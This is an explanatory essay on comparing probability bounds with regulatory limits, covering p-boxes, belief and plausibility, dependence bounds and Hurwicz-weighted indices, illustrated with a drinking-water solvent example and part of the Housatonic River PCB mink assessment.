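# Comply, Violate or Undecided: Comparing Probability Bounds with a Regulatory Limit

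## How a range of probabilities is compared with a limit

Many safety and environmental rules limit a quantity that varies, such as the concentration of a solvent in tap water or the radiation dose of people who live near a waste store. No engineer can promise that the quantity will never exceed its limit, so regulators often also set the highest probability of exceeding it that they will accept. To check compliance, an engineer estimates the probability and compares it with that maximum. The comparison is trivial when there is enough data to estimate the probability as a single figure. When evidence is thin, the engineer may know only that the probability lies between a lower and an upper bound. If the permitted maximum falls between those bounds, the engineer cannot tell from the evidence whether the rule is met or violated. This problem arises for drinking water, rivers, nuclear safety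 and, more recently, the most capable AI models, and the arithmetic is the same for all of them.

The two numbers in such a rule are easy to confuse. For example, a rule might allow no more than 5% of the wells in a district to contain more than 10 micrograms of solvent per litre. The 10 micrograms is the value limit, and the 5% is the permitted exceedance probability ("exceedance" is the engineers' word for going over a limit). Lowering either number makes the rule stricter. A lower value limit puts more wells over the limit, which raises the exceedance probability, while a lower permitted probability leaves the exceedance probability unchanged but reduces the maximum allowed.

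### Variation and ignorance

An exceedance probability can be hard to state for two reasons. The first is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from real variation or chance. For example, wells differ from each other, and the level in any one well changes with the seasons. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something that has a definite answer, such as how fast the solvent breaks down underground or what a well contains when the laboratory can report only "less than 2". Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) explain in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a handbook for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, that more study can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but can only improve the description of aleatory uncertainty.

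A probability distribution describes variation well. Whether it can also describe ignorance is an old dispute, and the case for working with ranges depends on the answer. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) asked a mailing list of risk analysts for the product of two numbers, given only that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied multiplied the endpoints and answered "between 0.06 and 0.2". Almost a third proposed a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws both numbers at random many times and tallies the products, with every value in each range equally likely. The simulated products also run from 0.06 to 0.2, but they cluster in the middle, so a product near 0.2 looks rare even though nothing in the question supports that. The product might be 0.2 every time, and the simulation would falsely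 reassure a regulator who cares about high values.

Bayesian statisticians, who treat probability as a measure of a person's belief, argue that a rational decision needs a single distribution, so the analyst should supply one. Dubois and Guyonnet (2011), in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*, object that once a distribution invented to fill a gap enters the calculation, it looks the same as a measured one. They accept that the decision-maker's attitude has to come in somewhere, but want it to come in at the end, where others can see it. That seems right for compliance questions, if only because the party that supplies the distribution is often the one that has to meet the limit.

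### Curves and weighted intervals

The usual summary of a varying quantity is its cumulative curve F(x), the probability that the quantity is at most x. When the evidence does not fix this curve, an analyst may still be able to draw one curve that it cannot rise above and another that it cannot fall below. Such a pair is a probability box, or p-box. In the definition of Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, it stands for every distribution whose cumulative curve stays between the two at all values of x. Reading off the probability of exceeding a value limit T takes one subtraction for each end, with a crossover that is easy to get wrong:

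- lower exceedance probability = 1 − (upper curve at T)
- upper exceedance probability = 1 − (lower curve at T)

An engineer can draw a p-box from very little information. Suppose the engineer knows only that a quantity cannot be negative and averages 2. If it exceeded 10 more than a fifth of the time, those values alone would push the average above 2. So the probability of exceeding 10 lies between 0 and 0.20, whatever the shape of the distribution.

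Evidence theory, which goes back to work by Arthur Dempster in 1967 and Glenn Shafer in 1976, starts from a list of intervals instead of two curves. The analyst gives each interval a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.15 on the interval from 7 to 12 means that 15% of the probability lies between 7 and 12, but the evidence is not enough to tell where. Weights can come from counting. If 15 out of 100 instrument readings are recorded as "7 to 12", that interval gets 0.15. Weights can also come from an expert's judgment of how much to trust each of several statements.

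Two sums then bound the probability of any event A, such as "the value is above 10". With m(E) for the weight on interval E, they are

- Bel(A) = the sum of m(E) over all intervals E that lie wholly inside A
- Pl(A) = the sum of m(E) over all intervals E that overlap A at all

Belief (Bel) is the total weight of evidence that implies the event, and plausibility (Pl) is the total weight of evidence that does not contradict it. Despite their names, neither has to describe anyone's state of mind. *Evidence Theory*, a manual page for Sandia's Dakota uncertainty software, describes them more usefully as the smallest and largest probabilities consistent with the evidence.

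For checking a limit, one identity does most of the work. Every interval either stays at or below T or reaches above it. Since the weights add up to 1, it follows that

Pl(x > T) = 1 − Bel(x ≤ T)

and, by the same argument, Bel(x > T) = 1 − Pl(x ≤ T). The identity has a practical side. A company that wants to show that exceedance has a probability of at most 0.10 needs evidence with a total weight of at least 0.90 which *implies* that the value stays within the limit. Evidence that is merely compatible with staying within it does not help.

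Weighted intervals can be converted to a p-box by adding up the weights in order of the intervals' left ends to get the upper curve, and in order of their right ends to get the lower one. This conversion can lose information. Ferson and colleagues show that equal weights on 1 to 3 and 2 to 4 give the same p-box as equal weights on 1 to 4 and 2 to 3, although only the second pair guarantees that half the probability lies between 2 and 3. The loss doesn't matter for a single limit T, because the bounds on the probability of exceeding T depend only on the two curves' values there. Destercke and colleagues therefore regard p-boxes as sufficient when the only question is whether a quantity violates a threshold.

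### The three verdicts

An analyst who has a lower and an upper exceedance probability compares both with the permitted one:

- **Comply**, if the upper exceedance probability is at most the permitted probability.
- **Violate**, if the lower exceedance probability is above the permitted probability.
- **Undecided**, in every other case.

If the largest probability that fits the evidence is within the limit, the true probability is too, wherever it lies in the range. If the smallest exceeds the limit, so does the true probability. When the limit falls between them, some of the values that fit the evidence comply with it and others violate it.

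Suppose that an analyst has put the following weights on four intervals and that the value limit is 10.

| Interval | Weight | Lies wholly above 10 | Reaches above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 0.50 | no | no |
| 4 to 9 | 0.30 | no | no |
| 7 to 12 | 0.15 | no | yes |
| 11 to 15 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| Weight of the "yes" rows | | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The belief in exceedance is 0.05 and its plausibility is 0.20, so the exceedance probability lies between 0.05 and 0.20. We can check the plausibility, since it should equal 1 minus the belief in staying within the limit. The intervals 2 to 6 and 4 to 9 lie wholly below 10, so that belief is 0.80, and 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

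If the rule permits a 0.25 probability of exceedance, the verdict is comply, since the upper bound of 0.20 is below 0.25. If it permits 0.02, the verdict is violate, since the lower bound of 0.05 is above 0.02. If it permits 0.10, the verdict is undecided, since 0.10 lies between the bounds. The evidence is the same in all three cases. Changing the value limit, however, would change the range. With a value limit of 8, the interval from 4 to 9 would also extend above the limit, and the range would run from 0.05 to 0.50.

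At 0.10, the verdict is undecided only because of one row of the table, the interval from 7 to 12. If a better instrument narrowed that interval to 7 to 9.5, the upper exceedance probability would drop to 0.05 and the verdict would become comply. If it narrowed the interval to 10.5 to 12, the lower exceedance probability would rise to 0.20 and the verdict would become violate. Narrowing the other three intervals would not change the verdict. This is a good practical reason to keep the intervals separate during the calculation, since the analyst can then see where new evidence could matter.

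The same row shows what happens when an analyst makes the indecision disappear by assumption. Spread each weight evenly over its interval, and two-fifths of the 0.15 lands above 10. The exceedance probability comes out at 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11, which breaks a rule that permits 0.10. Put each weight at the midpoint of its interval instead, and the 0.15 sits at 9.5, just under the limit. Exceedance is then 0.05, and the verdict is comply. Both shortcuts look innocent, and they lead to opposite answers. (Other methods replace the range by one weighted number on purpose, as a declared matter of policy.)

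Engineers who verify automatic control systems routinely use the three-way rule. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) divides the possible states of a system into boxes and computes, for each starting box, the smallest and largest probability that the system will behave as required. A box goes into a "yes" set if its whole range meets the required probability and a "no" set if its whole range misses it. The remaining boxes are undecided. The program then splits the boxes that contribute most to the uncertainty and recomputes the ranges.

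*Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) outlines a similar procedure, in which a program keeps splitting intervals until the largest probability of reaching an unsafe state falls below the safety threshold. Finer splitting does not always improve the bound immediately. In one example, the true maximum is 1/8. Cutting the range of one variable in half gives a bound of 1/2, while cutting it at two other points gives 3/4, which is further from the true value. Still, these programs work from an existing description of the system, so resolving an undecided result mainly takes more computing time. Resolving one about a river or an aquifer requires collecting evidence in the field, and enough evidence may not be available before the decision is due.

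### Failures that may share a cause

A range can include values both above and below the limit even when an analyst knows the exact probability of failure for every component, if the analyst doesn't know how those failures depend on each other. Suppose a harmful release happens only if two barriers both fail, each barrier fails with a probability of 0.01, and the rule permits a release probability of at most 0.001.

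The classical bounds for this situation bear the name of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. With a and b for the two failure probabilities, they are

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) give the proof in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*. The joint failure cannot be more probable than either individual failure, so its probability is at most the smaller of a and b. The probability that at least one barrier fails is a + b minus the joint probability. This cannot exceed 1, so the joint probability is at least a + b − 1. These bounds cannot be narrowed without further information, because each is reached under some form of dependence between the failures.

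The probability that both barriers fail is between 0 and 0.01. The limit of 0.001 lies within that range, so the verdict is undecided. Most analysts would nevertheless multiply the two failure probabilities, 0.01 and 0.01, to get 0.0001, and report compliance because this is a tenth of the limit. Multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one barrier does not change the probability that the other fails, and without that assumption the verdict remains undecided.

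The joint probability is 0.01 times the probability that the second barrier fails given that the first has failed, so it exceeds the limit of 0.001 once that conditional probability exceeds 0.1. If the barriers were independent, the conditional probability would be 0.01. By a formula that Ferson and colleagues discuss, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough to reach the limit, and most people would call such a correlation weak. A fire, a flood, a shared supplier or the same maintenance history could easily produce it. The 2004 report notes that such common-cause failures can often dominate random hardware failures in engineering practice.

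Partial knowledge of how the failures depend on each other settles the verdict only in some cases. If the engineer can argue that one failure never makes the other less likely, the range shrinks to between 0.0001 and 0.01, and the verdict remains undecided. If the engineer can argue that one failure never makes the other more likely, the range is 0 to 0.0001 and the verdict is comply, this time supported by an argument that a regulator can examine. How the system combines its parts also matters. If a release needed only one barrier to fail, its probability would lie between 0.01 and 0.02 under any dependence, and independence would give 0.0199. Not knowing the dependence therefore matters most in systems that rely on redundancy, which are often the ones with the strictest limits.

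The effect also occurs beyond simple on-or-off failures. In another of the 1996 examples, Ferson multiplies two quantities whose distributions are known and asks how often the product exceeds 14. The answer is 6.5% if the quantities are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 25% if nothing is known about their dependence. If the permitted frequency is 10%, a simulation that assumes independence indicates compliance even though the evidence leaves the matter undecided. Rerunning the simulation with every possible correlation does not always solve this, because correlation measures only one simple kind of dependence, and two quantities with zero correlation can still depend on each other.

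Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, observes that many analyses with p-boxes still assume independent inputs and that analysts rarely question this assumption. An analyst can therefore treat each input carefully, neglect the dependence between inputs, and still publish the result as a set of bounds. Iskandar keeps the p-box for each input and searches over all the ways of pairing the inputs that are consistent with those p-boxes. In his illustrative model, the analyses that ignored or simplified dependence produced narrower ranges.

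### What "undecided" does not mean

An undecided verdict is different from a 50% chance of violation. Destercke and colleagues mention a coin that somebody suspects of being unfair, so that the probability of heads lies between 1/4 and 3/4. They hold that no single probability can faithfully represent that state of knowledge. If a rule permitted heads with a probability of at most 0.6, a coin found to be even after a hundred thousand tosses would comply, while the suspect coin would be undecided because its range includes values both above and below 0.6.

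The position of the permitted probability within the range also does not give the probability of violation. In the worked example, two-thirds of the range from 0.05 to 0.20 lies above the permitted 0.10, but this does not mean that the probability of violation is two-thirds. *Robust estimation of risks from small samples* (Tindemans and Strbac, 2013) states that a p-box defines a set of permissible distributions without preferring any of them. An analyst who wants a probability of violation has to make a further assumption about which parts of the range are more likely.

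An undecided verdict does not mean that the risk is medium. A range from one in a million to one in a thousand is undecided against a limit of one in ten thousand, although many people would call every value in it small. A probability of exactly 0.10 is never undecided, whatever the limit. The width of a range does not determine the verdict by itself. Ranges from 0.099 to 0.101 and from 0 to 1 are both undecided against a limit of 0.10, even though the first narrows the probability to within 0.002 and the second represents total ignorance.

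Finally, an undecided verdict can be confused with the middle region in schemes that set two limits. Britain's safety regulators divide risks into three regions. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the Health and Safety Executive, describes an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation's framework for decisions also centres on tolerability. A risk can be known precisely and still lie in the middle region, where the remaining question is whether further precautions would be reasonable.

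Suppose the tolerable region lies between one in a million and one in ten thousand a year. A range from one in 500,000 to one in 50,000 falls wholly within that region, so the risk is classified as tolerable even though its exact probability is unknown. A range from one in 50,000 to one in 1,000 crosses the upper limit, so the classification is undecided because the risk may be tolerable or unacceptable.

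### Ranges from sampling

A confidence interval, like a range of exceedance probabilities, consists of two numbers with the truth supposedly between them, but it is derived differently. For example, a water company might test 30 wells chosen at random and find none above the value limit. If the true share of wells above that limit were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.095, so the upper 95% confidence limit is 0.095. If the permitted share is 0.10, the company complies. At 99% confidence, the upper limit for the same 30 wells is 0.142, and the verdict is undecided.

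The confidence level describes how the method performs over many such surveys. Limits computed this way would cover the true share at least 95% of the time, but those from any one survey may miss it. Ferson and colleagues make the same distinction for whole cumulative curves, where confidence limits drawn around the data can look exactly like a p-box. They write that these limits "are not certain bounds, but statistical ones", and in 2003 they considered it unclear what follows when an analyst combines them with sure bounds in later calculations. The Fréchet range for the two barriers has no such failure rate. If each barrier really does fail with a probability of 0.01, the probability that both fail is certain to be at most 0.01.

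More data also affects the two kinds of range differently. If the company had tested 300 wells and found all of them clean, the upper 95% limit would be about 0.01. But suppose the weights in the worked example came from an instrument that can only report intervals. A hundred thousand more readings would establish very precisely that 15% of the results come back as "7 to 12", but not how many of those values are above 10, so the range would still be 0.05 to 0.20. Ferson and colleagues note that even with very large samples, the bounds cannot come closer together than the measurement uncertainty allows. A company with an undecided verdict therefore needs to know which kind of range it has before it pays for more samples.

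Small samples cause a further problem, which Tindemans and Strbac met when studying blackouts on electricity grids. The textbook confidence interval assumes that averages follow a bell curve, an assumption that fails when observations are few or when rare, enormous events dominate the total. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that redraws samples from the existing data, can never produce a blackout larger than any on record. Tindemans and Strbac instead sort the observations and use the gaps between neighbouring values. Sampling theory determines how much probability each gap may hold, and their method assumes nothing about where in the gap that probability lies. The calculation therefore keeps sampling error separate from ignorance about what happens within the gaps, though both widen the final range.

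### Bounds that miss the truth

Every verdict depends on the true probability lying between the bounds. A verdict of comply may be false if the true probability is above the upper bound, as may a verdict of violate if it is below the lower one. Assuming that the two barriers are independent can produce bounds that exclude the true probability, and so can less visible errors. According to Dakota's manual, the software calculates belief and plausibility for a model's output by finding the smallest and largest output within every combination of input intervals, and it looks for them by sampling or optimisation. A search that misses the real extremes produces bounds that are too narrow. This error is unlikely to draw complaints, since narrow bounds look like a sign of good knowledge and turn undecided verdicts into firm ones.

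Some methods also give a probability that the bounds are correct. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool that uses data to design control policies for systems whose behaviour has not been described in equations. With a probability of at least 1 − β, where β is an error rate, all the probability intervals in the tool's model are correct. If they are, the system will meet its requirement with at least the probability that the tool reports. A compliance report could likewise give both the exceedance probability and the chance that the bounds are wrong, because leaving out the second number makes a statistical bound look certain.

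An analyst can always make the bounds safer by widening them. Dutreix and Coogan note that one can trivially obtain a valid model of any system by letting every probability in it range from 0 to 1. The resulting bounds always contain the true probability, but they leave the verdict undecided for any limit below 1. A regulator who insists on trustworthy bounds will therefore regularly meet undecided cases, and needs a default rule, fixed in advance, for handling them until they are resolved.

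## A solvent in drinking water: weighting the two bounds

A regulator who has to act on an undecided case can reduce the range to a single number by giving each bound a stated weight. Dubois and Guyonnet developed this idea in a 2011 study, using cancer risk from drinking water as the example. The contaminant is 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a solvent that toxicologists treat as a possible carcinogen with no safe dose. The example is hypothetical, but they print all its inputs, so anyone can check how the weighting affects the verdict.

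### The risk equation

The extra risk of cancer for one exposed person is

risk = S × (I × C × EF × ED) / (BW × AT)

The fraction is the average daily dose, in milligrams of solvent per kilogram of body weight. The slope factor S converts that dose into an extra probability of cancer. Body weight BW is fixed at 70 kg and the averaging time AT at 70 years, or 25,550 days. The other five inputs are uncertain.

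| Input | Lowest | Most plausible | Highest | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, solvent in the water (mg per litre) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.020 | probability distribution |
| ED, duration of exposure (years) | 10 | 30 | 50 | probability distribution |
| I, water drunk (litres per day) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | range with a most plausible value |
| EF, days of exposure per year | 200 | 250 | 350 | range with a most plausible value |
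| S, slope factor (per mg/kg per day) | 0.02 | 0.057 | 0.1 | range with a most plausible value |

The example assumes that there are enough water samples to justify a distribution for C, and enough statistics on how long people stay in one home to justify one for ED. Information on the other three parameters is poorer. The most plausible value of the slope factor comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and experts proposed the lower and upper limits of its range.

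The health authority's limit is a risk of 1 in 100,000, or 10 in a million. The equation gives a risk of 3.6 in a million with every input at its most plausible value, and 49 in a million with every input at its highest. The value limit is itself a probability, so the engineer wants to know how probable it is that a person's cancer risk stays below 10 in a million.

### Combining random draws with intervals

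Each range with a most plausible value can be drawn as a triangle, with height 0 at the ends of the range and height 1 at the most plausible value. Mathematicians call this a fuzzy interval, and it can be read as a stack of nested intervals. A cut at height 0 gives the whole range, which the expert is sure contains the true value. A cut at height 0.5 gives a narrower interval, which the expert is at least 50% confident contains the true value, and a cut at height 1 gives only the most plausible value.

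Guyonnet, Bourgine and colleagues (2003), in *Hybrid Approach for Addressing Uncertainty in Risk Assessments*, combined such triangles with Monte Carlo simulation. For the drinking water example, the method runs as follows:

1. Draw one concentration and one exposure duration at random from their distributions.
2. Choose a height and cut all three triangles there, which gives an interval for each of the other inputs.
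3. Find the smallest and largest risk that the equation gives within those intervals.
4. Keep the same draw and repeat steps 2 and 3 at other heights.
5. Make a new draw and start again.

Dubois and Guyonnet used 100 draws and ten cuts. One draw might give 0.012 mg per litre and 35 years. Since the risk rises with every input, the low ends of the input ranges give the smallest risk and the high ends give the largest.

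| Height of the cut | Litres per day | Days per year | Slope factor | Risk, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2.5 | 200 to 350 | 0.02 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 20.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 to 2 | 225 to 300 | 0.0385 to 0.0785 | 2.5 to 11.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 250 | 0.057 | 5.0 |

The first two risk intervals extend above the limit of 10, and the last does not. The top of the interval falls to 10 at a cut height of about 0.57, so for this person about 43% of the possible cuts give an interval entirely within the limit, and all of them give one at least partly within it. Averaging these two shares over the draws gives the belief and the plausibility, respectively, that the risk stays below the limit.

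The first version of the method used a different comparison between its output and the limit, which turned out to be too conservative. In *Postprocessing the Hybrid Method for Addressing Uncertainty in Risk Assessments*, Baudrit, Guyonnet and Dubois (2005) replaced that comparison with this count from evidence theory.

Cutting all three triangles at the same height also assumes that the sources behind the three ranges are completely dependent, so that if one expert is far off, the others are equally far off. A variant draws a separate height for each triangle. According to Dubois and Guyonnet, an earlier comparison found that the two give very similar results.

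### 95%, or somewhere between 62% and 100%

The combined method puts the probability of staying below the limit between 62% and 100%. Dubois and Guyonnet also ran an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, treating the three triangles as probability distributions and drawing every input independently, and got 95%.

In this model the slope factor is one unknown number that applies to everybody, but the simulation draws a new value each time, as though it varied from person to person. The results cluster in the middle, as they did in Ferson's multiplication question. Dubois and Guyonnet point out that the spread of the result shrinks further with each poorly known input an analyst handles this way.

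Recalculated with the paper's inputs, the probability of staying below the limit is over 99% if all three poorly known inputs are at their most plausible values, but about 13% if all three are at the top of their ranges. The 95% figure averages over such differences, so an official who sees only that figure cannot tell that the evidence allows both results.

The same recalculation also shows that the lower bound of 62% is an average rather than a worst case. It averages the lower bounds for the individual cuts, which rise from 13% at the bottom of the triangles to over 99% at the peak. If the experts had given only the ends of their ranges, the result would have been "between 13% and 100%". The 62% therefore depends on how far one trusts their most plausible values.

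The example sets no permitted exceedance probability, so compliance is still an open question. The exceedance probability lies between 0 and 38%. The verdict would be "comply" under a rule that permitted 40% and "undecided" under one that permitted 10%. Anyone relying on the Monte Carlo figure of 5% would report compliance with both rules. No rule could produce the verdict "violate", because the lower bound is 0.

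A stricter value limit, such as 1 in a million, would change that. hyriskR, a free software package that Dubois, Guyonnet and three colleagues released in 2018, includes the same example and computes a probability of at most 14.4% of staying below that limit. The exceedance probability is therefore at least 85.6%, and the verdict would be "violate" under almost any rule.

The gap between the single figure and the range can be even larger in relative terms. *Dealing with imperfect knowledge in natural hazard assessments* (Rohmer, 2026) presents a flood model in which the river's flow has a long measured record, but the friction of the river bed is estimated from five imprecise observations and expert opinion. Ordinary Monte Carlo gives a flooding probability of about 0.2%, while the combined method gives 0 to 2%. If the town's flood defences had to keep the probability below 1%, they would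 pass on the Monte Carlo figure but not on the range, because its upper end is above the limit.

### Measuring more

When the range is too wide, Dubois and Guyonnet say an official can order more measurements of the poorly known inputs or weight the two bounds. They prefer measurement where time and budget allow.

In this example, one study would probably not be enough to decide the case. If the rule required a 95% probability of staying below the limit, and new toxicology fixed the slope factor at its most plausible value, the lower bound would rise from 62% to about 85%, leaving the case undecided. Fixing the water intake alone would raise the bound by about as much. Fixing both would raise it to about 98%, enough to comply. These figures assume that the new data confirm the present best guesses, which they might not. A water company can survey how much people drink, but it can hardly determine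 the solvent's cancer potency before its permit comes up for renewal.

### The confidence index and its rival

Dubois and Guyonnet propose a "confidence index" for cases where no more evidence will come in time. It is based on a 1951 suggestion by the economist Leonid Hurwicz that someone who knows only an option's best and worst outcomes could rate it by a weighted average of the two. The weight on the best outcome expresses optimism. Dubois and Guyonnet put 1/3 on the optimistic bound and 2/3 on the pessimistic one, because the public dislikes environmental risk. These weights give an index of 80%.

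The index applies these weights to the quantiles of the optimistic and pessimistic curves. This gives a higher result than averaging the two probabilities, which would be 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 62%, or about 75%. The 75% quantile is the risk that 75% of cases stay below. In hyriskR's run of the example, it is 2.7 in a million on the optimistic curve and 11.5 in a million on the pessimistic one. Their weighted average is 1/3 × 2.7 + 2/3 × 11.5, or 8.6 in a million. That is below the limit of 10, so on the averaged curve the probability of staying within the limit must be more than 75%. Repeating the step for every quantile produces the whole curve, which reaches the limit at 80%.

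Dubois and Guyonnet prefer to average quantiles because averaging probabilities can add randomness that is not in the evidence. Suppose a risk is a fixed number, and we know only that it lies between 2 and 11 in a million. Averaging the probabilities treats the risk as 2 in a million with probability 1/3 and 11 in a million with probability 2/3. For an interval from a to b and an optimistic weight α, this adds a variance of α(1 − α)(b − a)². Averaging the quantiles gives one fixed number, 8 in a million. Both methods give the same expected value.

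That argument is good if the aim is a single curve that describes the risk, but weaker for a pass-or-fail decision. For the interval from 2 to 11, the averaged value is 8, which is below the limit of 10, so the index is 100% even though the true risk may well be 11. If the top of the interval were just above 14, the averaged value would exceed 10 and the index would drop to 0%. Averaging the probabilities instead would give 1/3 in both cases. The index can therefore be 100% when the evidence leaves the verdict undecided, and officials are unlikely to realize this from its name.

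Dubois and Guyonnet borrowed the name from weather forecasting, partly because "confidence" has positive connotations. The name makes it easy to mistake the 80% for a statistical confidence level, but the figure is not based on a success rate.

### How far the weight decides the case

Suppose again that the rule requires a 95% probability of staying below the limit. With direct averaging and an optimistic weight α, the case passes if

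0.62 + 0.38α ≥ 0.95

which means that α must be at least 0.87. With quantile averaging, a recalculation from the published inputs puts the crossing at about two-thirds. Dubois and Guyonnet's weight of 1/3 fails either way. The evidence is the same for an official who chooses 0.3 and one who chooses 0.9, but one of them refuses the water and the other accepts it.

The choice of averaging formula can also decide a case. If the rule required 78%, then with a weight of 1/3 the result would pass when quantiles are averaged (80%) but fail when probabilities are averaged (75%).

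This always happens when the verdict is undecided, because some weights then pass the case and others fail it. A weight of 0 treats every undecided case as a violation, and a weight of 1 treats every one as compliance. Hurwicz weighting also allows policies between these two. Dubois and Guyonnet reject both extremes, arguing that a risk-averse public would not accept relying on the optimistic bound alone, and that relying on the pessimistic bound alone would ignore all the evidence for lower risks.

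Theory gives some support to the form of the rule. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) reviews a result by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz that, under a few conditions on rational choice in complete ignorance, only the best and worst consequences of each option can matter. The main alternative, treating all possibilities as equally likely, breaks one of these conditions. In Denœux's example, an investor who uses this alternative changes his choice after splitting one economic scenario into two, with and without life on Mars. For weighted ranges, Dubois and Guyonnet rely on the economist Jean-Yves Jaffray, who extended the usual axioms of expected utility and found that only the two endpoints of each interval should matter.

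None of these results gives the weight. That may matter less when Hurwicz's rule is used to rank options, as in *Robust optimization with belief functions* (2023), which seeks the solution with the lowest weighted cost. The same weight applies to every candidate there, and one candidate may rank first over a wide range of weights. A compliance check compares a single case with a fixed number, so the result can depend on the weight alone.

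### Who chooses the weight, and when

Dubois and Guyonnet accept that the weight is subjective. They argue that this judgment belongs to the decision-maker and is applied only once, after the evidence has gone through the calculation intact. They also want the index always shown with the two bounds. Readers who disagree with the weight in "62% to 100%, index 80% at a weight of 1/3" can work out another answer, whereas with only "95%" they would have to search the simulation for the assumptions about water intake and cancer potency that produced it.

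They do not think that this contradicts Bayesian decision theory. They agree that an official ultimately acts as if on a single probability. But they write that the theory does not require an analyst to supply a distribution for every gap when the analyst is only collecting information and no decision is at stake.

Engineers at the French nuclear safety institute IRSN had argued for the opposite order. Chojnacki, Baccou and Destercke (2007), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Efficiency in the Treatment of Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainty*, ask the decision-maker to state in advance which quantile matters, how cautious to be about ignorance, and how accurate the numbers must be. They do so because a nuclear safety model can take so long to run that computing the full set of intervals is impractical. In one of their examples, choosing the summary in advance reduces the number of interval calculations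 from 2,100 to 100.

Another reason to choose the weight early is that an official who sees "62% to 100%" before picking one knows which weights will pass the case, and so does the company lobbying for one. The rule can fix the weight beforehand even if the calculation applies it last. That would keep the range intact and the judgment visible, as Dubois and Guyonnet want, while making it harder to choose the weight for its result.

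### Later use and criticism

The index is now found mainly in hyriskR. The package's website lists research papers and a thesis, dated 2017 to 2025, on sea level, coastal flooding, shoreline change, debris flows and soil chemistry. These used the package, though not necessarily the index, and none is a regulator's decision.

The hyriskR function that computes the index, *summary_1cdf*, sets the weight to 0.5 unless the user changes it, according to its manual page. An analyst who accepts the default may not notice that they have made the choice Dubois and Guyonnet reserved for the decision-maker. The manual calls the weight "aversion", but the formula in the tutorial appears to apply it to the optimistic curve. If so, a user who raises the "aversion" to be more careful gets a more lenient answer.

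Wider uptake has been slow. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, started from about 370 publications and found that probabilistic methods still predominate and that alternatives have had limited practical use in many fields. They left p-boxes out of their main classification because they focused on methods in common operational use.

Some critics see no need for the alternatives. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) agrees with what it describes as the majority, who see no reason why probabilities cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, says it is not yet clear how much fuzzy methods add to probabilistic ones.

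They have a point about the drinking water example. Much of what is wrong with the 95% comes from running the simulation in a single loop. A Bayesian could fix the slope factor and the other two unknowns, simulate the variation between people, and then repeat this for other values of the unknowns. The average would still be 95%, but the results for each set of values would range from about 13% to 100%, so the official would see how much the result depends on the unknowns. The Bayesian would still have to say how probable each slope factor is, which an expert who has offered only a range and a best guess has not done.

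In *Framing epistemic uncertainties through bounding strategy in risk assessments*, Rohmer, Loschetter and colleagues (2016) applied bounds to natural hazards and the underground storage of carbon dioxide. They found that bounds show clearly how much is unknown, but they warn that communicating them carelessly can undermine users' confidence in the whole analysis. Dubois and Guyonnet added the index with decision-makers in mind, since they expected a wide interval to confuse them.

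## PCBs and mink on the Housatonic River: bringing in other evidence

Weighting the two bounds is mainly for regulators who cannot wait for more evidence. On the Housatonic River, which flows through Massachusetts and Connecticut, regulators could gather other evidence by feeding river fish to captive mink, looking for mink tracks in winter and watching birds nest.

A General Electric (GE) plant in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, had released polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals, into the river. Under an agreement that a federal court entered in 2000, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to assess the risk to wildlife downstream. It published the assessment in July 2003, sent it to seven outside reviewers and issued a revised version in November 2004. The assessors used both probability bounds and an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation. Scott Ferson, who helped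 to develop p-boxes, contributed to EPA's replies to its critics.

### From 27 fish to a risk curve

The assessors first estimated how much PCB a mink swallows each day. Moore, in *Estimating and Presenting Uncertainties in Empirical Data and Modeling Results*, a set of slides by a consultant on the project, gives an equation that amounts to

dose = M × T × the sum, over all kinds of prey, of (C × P) / (A × E)

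M is the energy a mink uses per day for each kilogram of its weight, and T is the share of its time it spends in the contaminated area. For each kind of prey, C is the PCB concentration, P is its share of the diet, E is its energy content per kilogram, and A is the fraction of that energy the mink absorbs.

For C the assessors used an average, because a mink hunts over a wide area and its meals even out the differences between one fish and the next. But they had only a sample from which to estimate the average. In the stretch called Reach 5 they had 27 whole fish. Assuming that concentrations follow a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve), they calculated confidence limits on the mean as

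exp(m + s²/2 + H × s/√(n − 1))

where m = 3.812 is the mean of the logarithms, s = 0.436 their standard deviation, n = 27 the number of fish, and H a figure from a statistical table. With H = 1.90 the formula gives an upper limit of 58.5 mg of PCBs per kilogram of fish. With H = −1.63 it gives a lower limit of 43.3.

The probability bounds analysis used both limits to produce a lower and an upper curve for the dose. If mink ate nothing but fish, this input alone would make doses on the upper curve 35% larger than those on the lower curve. The analysis then converted each dose into a percentage decline in fecundity, using a dose-response curve that relates dose to the number of kits per female. This gave two risk curves, which show the lower and upper probability of a decline of at least 10%, 20% or any other size.

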